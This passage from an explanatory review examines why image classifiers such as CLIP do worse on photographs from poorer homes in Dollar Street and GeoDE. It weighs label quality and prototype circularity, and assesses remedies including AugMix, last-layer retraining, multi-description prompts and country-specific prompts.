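Using a different model to choose the prototypes probably wouldn't help. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that 115 models more accurate than ResNet-50 classified the ImageNet prototypes correctly 99.4% of the time on average. Images that are easy for one good model are easy for others, but they aren't necessarily typical of what people own. Most of the Dollar Street prototypes probably came from richer homes, since the models were more accurate there. If so, the labels partly measure how much a home differs from a rich one.

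Circularity can't explain everything, because it doesn't predict which labels will matter. Pose was one of the most common differences from the prototypes, yet it is not among CLIP's main weaknesses. A useful check would be to choose prototypes separately from each income group and see whether texture still ranked first.

### Doubtful labels

Wrong labels could produce the same pattern as a real weakness in the models. Suppose a photograph of leaves is labeled "toilet paper". An annotator will mark its texture and shape as different from the prototypes, and CLIP will be marked wrong if it doesn't choose "toilet paper". Texture and shape do have the highest error ratios for toilet paper in low-income homes, at 3.3 and 2.7.

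Reviewers rejected about half of the 18.1% of labels in dispute, or roughly 9% of all labels in the study. Toilet paper, refrigerators and toothbrushes were the most disputed classes. Local and outside reviewers rejected labels at similar rates, which is evidence against unfamiliarity as the cause but doesn't show that the labels are right.

The researchers compared reviewers by region and not by income, so a well-off city dweller counted as local even when judging a photograph of a poor rural home. The regions were also broad, so a reviewer in Nigeria could count as local for a photograph from Malawi.

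Toilet paper, sofas, showers and kitchen sinks are among both the ten classes with the most disputed labels and the ten with the widest income gaps. Five of the ten classes whose appearance varies most with income are also among the most disputed. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues had found that in ImageNet, too, models did worst on the factors with the most labelling errors. Richards and colleagues describe Dollar Street's labels as "high-quality ground truth", although three of them, including Bouchacourt, had worked on the study that found the disputes.

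Bad labels probably don't explain the whole gap. Ceilings look very different in rich and poor homes, yet when reviewers checked ceiling images whose label the first annotator had disputed, they rejected the label in only 15% of their judgements. Gustafson and colleagues don't report the income gap without the disputed images, but anyone could calculate it, because the published annotations record each home's income and whether the first annotator accepted the label.

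Later work suggests that the problem may be larger than 18.1%. *Culture Affordance Atlas* used AI models to name the object in each Dollar Street photograph, and the name didn't match the label 38% of the time, on average across topics. The mismatches include a straw mat labelled "bed", where the label is arguably right about what the object is for. They also include charcoal labelled "toothpaste" in a Malawian home on $84 a month, where the family cleans their teeth with it.

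In the same study's caption test, describing objects by function instead of by name narrowed the retrieval gap between richer and poorer homes by a median of 6 points for CLIP and 11 for SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind. Only the wording changed, so part of the original gap came from the names. However, some of the narrowing may reflect worse results for richer homes.

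## What narrows the gaps, and what do the authors ask of the field?

Retraining the final layer of a model on photographs from around the world narrowed the regional gap on Dollar Street more than any other remedy the authors tried. Part of the improvement probably came from the model learning the test's own labels. Changes in training technique had small, mixed effects. A new way of describing classes to CLIP raised its accuracy on photographs from the poorest homes by about two and a half points.

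### Training techniques

Richards and colleagues tested pretrained ResNet-50 models to see whether five standard techniques for making classifiers more robust also narrow the regional gap. AugMix trains a model on blends of randomly distorted copies of each picture, and Deep AugMix adds stronger distortions made with a neural network. CutMix pastes a patch of one training picture onto another. Anti-aliasing smooths the signals inside the network, so moving an object by a few pixels has less effect. Texture debiasing trains a model on pictures repainted in the styles of different paintings, to push it to rely more on shape.

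| ResNet-50 version | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Average on generalization benchmarks (%) | GeoDE regional gap (points) | Dollar Street regional gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.34 | 30.28 | 4.96 | 15.16 |
| AugMix | 77.53 | 32.51 | 3.10 | 14.22 |
| Deep AugMix | 76.73 | 32.92 | 5.22 | 13.53 |
| CutMix | 78.58 | 29.43 | 4.38 | 16.10 |
| Anti-aliasing | 77.41 | 30.09 | 5.54 | 13.46 |
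| Texture debiasing | 76.73 | 31.13 | 4.70 | 16.20 |

Only AugMix narrowed both gaps, and it also raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points. Each of the other techniques narrowed one gap and widened the other. AugMix's result looks fragile, because Deep AugMix, which builds on the same distortions, had a wider GeoDE gap than the standard model. Each technique was tested on only one model, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

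The texture-debiased model has the widest Dollar Street gap in the table above, even though texture was the factor most associated with CLIP's errors in poorer homes. But Gustafson and colleagues had reported success with the same remedy on a ResNet-50. Top-5 accuracy rose from 25.2% to 29.3% on low-income images that annotators had marked for texture, and from 18.6% to 21.6% on African images with the same mark.

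Both results can be true because they measure different things. Gustafson and colleagues looked only at images with the texture label, which covers about a tenth of low-income images. A gain of 4.1 points on those images adds only 0.4 points to accuracy for the whole low-income group, or about 16 more correctly classified photographs at most. Richards and colleagues compared top-1 accuracy on all European and African images, where accuracy can rise slightly in Africa while rising more in Europe.

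Gustafson and colleagues describe texture debiasing as a way to improve "performance disparities". It helped with one kind of difficult image, but they don't report its effect on images from high-income homes, so their result doesn't show that the income gap narrowed.

### More varied training photographs

Of the 98 models in the benchmark study, DINOv2 had the smallest regional gap on GeoDE, at 2.46 points, but it still had a significant gap on Dollar Street. The version tested is mid-sized, with 86 million parameters. Richards and colleagues credit its curated training data. They may be right, but DINOv2 also learns differently from most of the other models. Its makers built the training set by searching web images for ones similar to existing collections such as ImageNet, so they weren't selecting for geographic balance.

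A more direct test is to train on photographs from the neglected regions. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have used last-layer retraining, which changes only the step that turns the model's representation of an image into a class.

Ramaswamy and colleagues, who made GeoDE, did this first, using a ResNet-50. They kept the number of training images at 38,353 but replaced more than three-quarters of the ImageNet pictures with GeoDE photographs. Accuracy on separate GeoDE test images rose from 62.7% to 86.7% for Africa and from 69.9% to 90.0% for Europe. The regional gap halved, from 7.2 points to 3.6.

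Europe gained 20 points, but ImageNet already has plenty of European pictures, so most of that gain probably came from learning GeoDE's style of photograph. Africa gained about four points more, and that difference is a better guide to the benefit of geographic variety.

Because the matching style could inflate their results, the researchers also tested the model on 13 kinds of object in Dollar Street. Average accuracy rose from 60% to 69%, although accuracy fell for dustbins, stoves and medicine. They didn't break these results down by region.

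In the reverse experiment, Richards and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ViT on Dollar Street and tested it on both datasets, using the 20 GeoDE classes that overlap with Dollar Street's. They report further runs with different amounts of training data in an appendix.

| ViT | Dollar Street accuracy (%) | Dollar Street gap (points) | GeoDE accuracy (%) | GeoDE gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
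| Before retraining | 23.46 | 17.12 | 65.44 | 4.86 |
| Retrained, main result | 76.84 | 5.47 | 76.97 | 1.64 |
| Appendix, 5% of the data | 52.79 | 9.20 | 71.51 | 3.97 |
| Appendix, 50% of the data | 73.51 | 3.11 | 76.20 | 2.59 |
| Appendix, all the data | 76.90 | 1.82 | 76.56 | 4.29 |

The gap on Dollar Street shrank in every run. The GeoDE result matters more, because it would show that the benefit carries over to photographs from another source, but it differs between the paper's two tables. The GeoDE gap fell by two-thirds in the main result, but in the appendix run on all the data it fell by about half a point, which is less than the stated margin of 0.78.

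The two experiments produced nearly identical accuracies, so it is odd that their gaps differ so much. The gaps would agree, within the stated margins, if the two gap figures in the main table were swapped. Retraining would then have widened the GeoDE gap slightly, to 5.47 points. Nothing in the paper confirms a mix-up, but the evidence that the smaller gap carries over to GeoDE is weak until someone repeats the experiment.

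### How much did the model learn about labels?

Retraining on Dollar Street raised the model's accuracy on that dataset from 23% to 77%. Before retraining, its predictions were limited to ImageNet classes that only loosely matched Dollar Street's labels, such as "toyshop" for "toys" and "medicine cabinet" for "medication". Retraining taught the model Dollar Street's own labels, so the increase in accuracy doesn't measure how much better it became at recognising household objects.

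Two comparisons give a rough idea of how much this matters. Retraining on only 5% of the data produced more than half of the total gain, and an ordinary version of CLIP, which needs no translated labels, scores 51.5%. Neither comparison isolates the effect of labels, because CLIP is a different model and even 5% of the data includes some homes that are new to the ViT. But labels could plausibly account for around half of the rise. They could also account for some of the narrowing if the original translation excluded more photographs from Africa than from Europe.

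The results may also be inflated because Dollar Street has many pictures of each home. Richards and colleagues don't say whether they kept each home's photographs together when they split the data into training and test sets. If they didn't, the model may have been tested on homes that were also in its training set.

Their experiment with the share of Western training images is stronger evidence that varied data helps, because every version of the model learned from Dollar Street's labels.

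### Describing a class in more than one way

CLIP and similar models allow a remedy without new training. *Embracing Diversity* (Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues, 2024) changed only the text that the model compares with a photograph. Bouchacourt and Mark Ibrahim co-led the project.

In standard zero-shot classification with CLIP, researchers write about 80 phrases for each class, such as "a photo of a pear" and "a drawing of a pear". CLIP turns each phrase into a list of numbers, and the researchers average these lists into one, which tends to represent a typical pear. CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones.

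The new method keeps many descriptions of each class separate. A language model, Vicuna-13B, lists the kinds of pear, the states a pear can be in, its visible features, and the objects and places that often appear with it. The researchers add general attributes that could apply to any object, including size, material, country and income level. CLIP turns each description into its own list of numbers, giving hundreds per class. The score of class c for a photograph x is then

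score(x, c) = (1/k) × the sum of the k highest similarities between x and the descriptions of c.

The researchers used k = 16. Their main example is the Arctic fox, which CLIP recognises 52.0% of the time, compared with 84.5% for a typical fox. Its white coat makes it look more like a typical wolf. The table uses invented similarities and only four descriptions per class to show how the method can correct this.

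| Invented similarities to a photograph of an Arctic fox | Fox | Wolf |
|---|---|---|
| Closest description | 0.32 (Arctic fox) | 0.29 (wolf in snow) |
| Second | 0.30 (white fox) | 0.28 (grey wolf) |
| Third | 0.22 (red fox) | 0.26 (howling wolf) |
| Fourth | 0.20 (fox in a garden) | 0.25 (wolf in a pack) |
| Average of all four | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Average of the closest two (k = 2) | 0.31 | 0.285 |

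Counting only the two closest descriptions gives the answer "fox", whereas counting all of them gives "wolf" because "red fox" and "fox in a garden" lower the fox score. Similarly, a description of an unusual stove can match a photograph without resembling every other stove.

Moayeri and colleagues compared their method with the standard one and with several alternatives. One of these, WaffleCLIP, adds random words or characters to the class name. It is a useful control because any gain it produces can't come from the meaning of the descriptions. The table also includes results from the preprint's appendix for BLIP-2, another model that matches images with text.

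| Accuracy (%) | Standard | Random descriptors | Multiple descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Dollar Street, all images | 51.51 | 51.37 | 52.70 |
| CLIP, Dollar Street, worst income group | 34.76 | 34.97 | 37.21 |
| CLIP, GeoDE, worst region | 86.63 | 89.06 | 89.12 |
| BLIP-2, Dollar Street, all images | 50.91 | 51.07 | 51.96 |
| BLIP-2, Dollar Street, worst income group | 31.89 | 33.05 | 32.78 |
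| BLIP-2, GeoDE, worst region | 87.95 | 88.85 | 89.07 |

With CLIP on Dollar Street, the descriptions clearly helped. Accuracy for the worst income group rose by 2.45 points, twice the gain for all images, while random words made almost no difference. But the gap between that group and the overall average only narrowed from 16.8 to 15.5 points. On GeoDE, random words did almost as well as the real descriptions. With BLIP-2 on Dollar Street, random words did slightly better than the real descriptions for the worst income group. The researchers call the BLIP-2 results "similar", which is true of overall accuracy but not of accuracy for the worst income group, which matters most here.

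If k is very large, the method averages all the descriptions and recognizes unusual objects less well. As k falls, accuracy at first improves both overall and on the worst classes. Below a certain point, accuracy on the worst classes keeps improving but overall accuracy drops, because a single misleading match can decide the answer. A developer can therefore choose k based on how much overall accuracy to give up for the worst classes.

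The method also depends on what the two models have learned. The researchers checked 300 of the language model's answers and found no errors, but elsewhere the model had listed the gibbon, an ape, as a kind of monkey. A description such as "clay stove" helps only if CLIP learned in training what a clay stove looks like.

### Adding a country or an income to the prompt

Nwatu, Ignat and Mihalcea (2025), in *Uplifting Lower-Income Data*, tested a simpler change of wording by adding a country or an income level to the prompt, as in "a photo of cutlery from a poor country". The model had to find images instead of classifying them. If Dollar Street has 100 photographs of cutlery, the model picks the 100 images that best match the prompt, and recall is the share of the cutlery photographs it finds. The table gives results for a multilingual model related to CLIP.

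| Household income | Recall, plain prompt (%) | Recall, "poor country" prompts (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 22.4 | 29.6 | +7.2 |
| Second quarter | 36.0 | 34.0 | −2.0 |
| Third quarter | 45.7 | 32.6 | −13.1 |
| Richest quarter | 43.6 | 27.9 | −15.7 |

The plain prompt left a gap of 21.2 points between the richest and poorest homes. With the new wording, the poorest homes came out slightly ahead, but more than two-thirds of that change came from worse results for the richest homes. Even prompts about rich countries raised recall for the poorest homes, by 2.9 points. Nwatu and colleagues suggest that any such addition moves the model away from its default representation of an object, which comes from wealthier homes.

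Naming the actual country in the prompt worked better, raising average recall for lower-income homes from 29.5% to 41.2% across 42 countries. The model also began to find pit latrines and leaves used as toilet paper. Some of this gain may come from recognising the country instead of the object, since "from Cameroon" favours any picture that looks Cameroonian. Translating the prompt into a widely spoken local language made results worse in 35 of 39 countries.

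Nwatu and colleagues see these prompts mainly as a way to find pictures of poorer homes to add to unbalanced datasets. They advise against using the prompts to favour one group in systems that serve everyone.

### What the authors want to change

Bouchacourt and her co-authors start from the principle that recognition systems "should work equally well across groups of individuals", as Gustafson and colleagues put it. Richards and colleagues argue that general progress alone won't achieve this, because better benchmark scores and larger models didn't narrow the gaps. They want developers to make geographic fairness an explicit goal, and researchers to report results for each region or other subgroup as well as the average. They also call for large training sets that represent the whole world.

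Reporting results by subgroup is the easiest of these to justify. It takes little extra work once a test set records where its images come from, and it is useful whatever causes the gap. The case for new training data depends on existing data being a main cause, which is likely but unproven. New data could also be very expensive. At GeoDE's price of $1.08 an image, 400 million photographs, as many as the original CLIP was trained on, would cost $432 million.

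Collecting images from the web is far cheaper, but it can reproduce the problem. Nwatu and colleagues point out that the makers of LAION-5B, one version of LAION, used CLIP to decide which images to keep. That filter is liable to discard the photographs CLIP fails to recognise. More pictures also won't help a classifier identify objects that aren't among its classes. *Culture Affordance Atlas* lists 100 less common household objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots. Only eight are among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and none are among GeoDE's 40.

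Richards and colleagues don't present their remedies as sufficient, because the geographic datasets cover so few kinds of object. They also say no single benchmark can measure reliability perfectly. Gustafson and colleagues call their work "only a first attempt" at explaining and reducing the differences.

The gap itself is also a flawed target, because a developer could close it by making the model worse for rich households, which is largely what the "poor country" prompts did. Such a model would satisfy the principle of working equally well but wouldn't be much use to anyone. Reporting the accuracy of the worst-served group beside the gap, as Moayeri and colleagues do for income and region, makes this kind of levelling down easier to spot.

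None of the three papers measured harm to users. They tested models on collections of photographs, and how much a gap in accuracy there matters depends on the product. A photo album that misfiles a stove is a nuisance, but an app that misidentifies a blind person's medicine could be dangerous. Gustafson and colleagues mention medical imaging as a reason for concern, citing COVID-19 models that relied on the font a hospital used on its scans, but that is a different kind of system and error. Estimating the harm from object recognition would require data on how often people in poorer homes rely on these products and what happens when they make a mistake.
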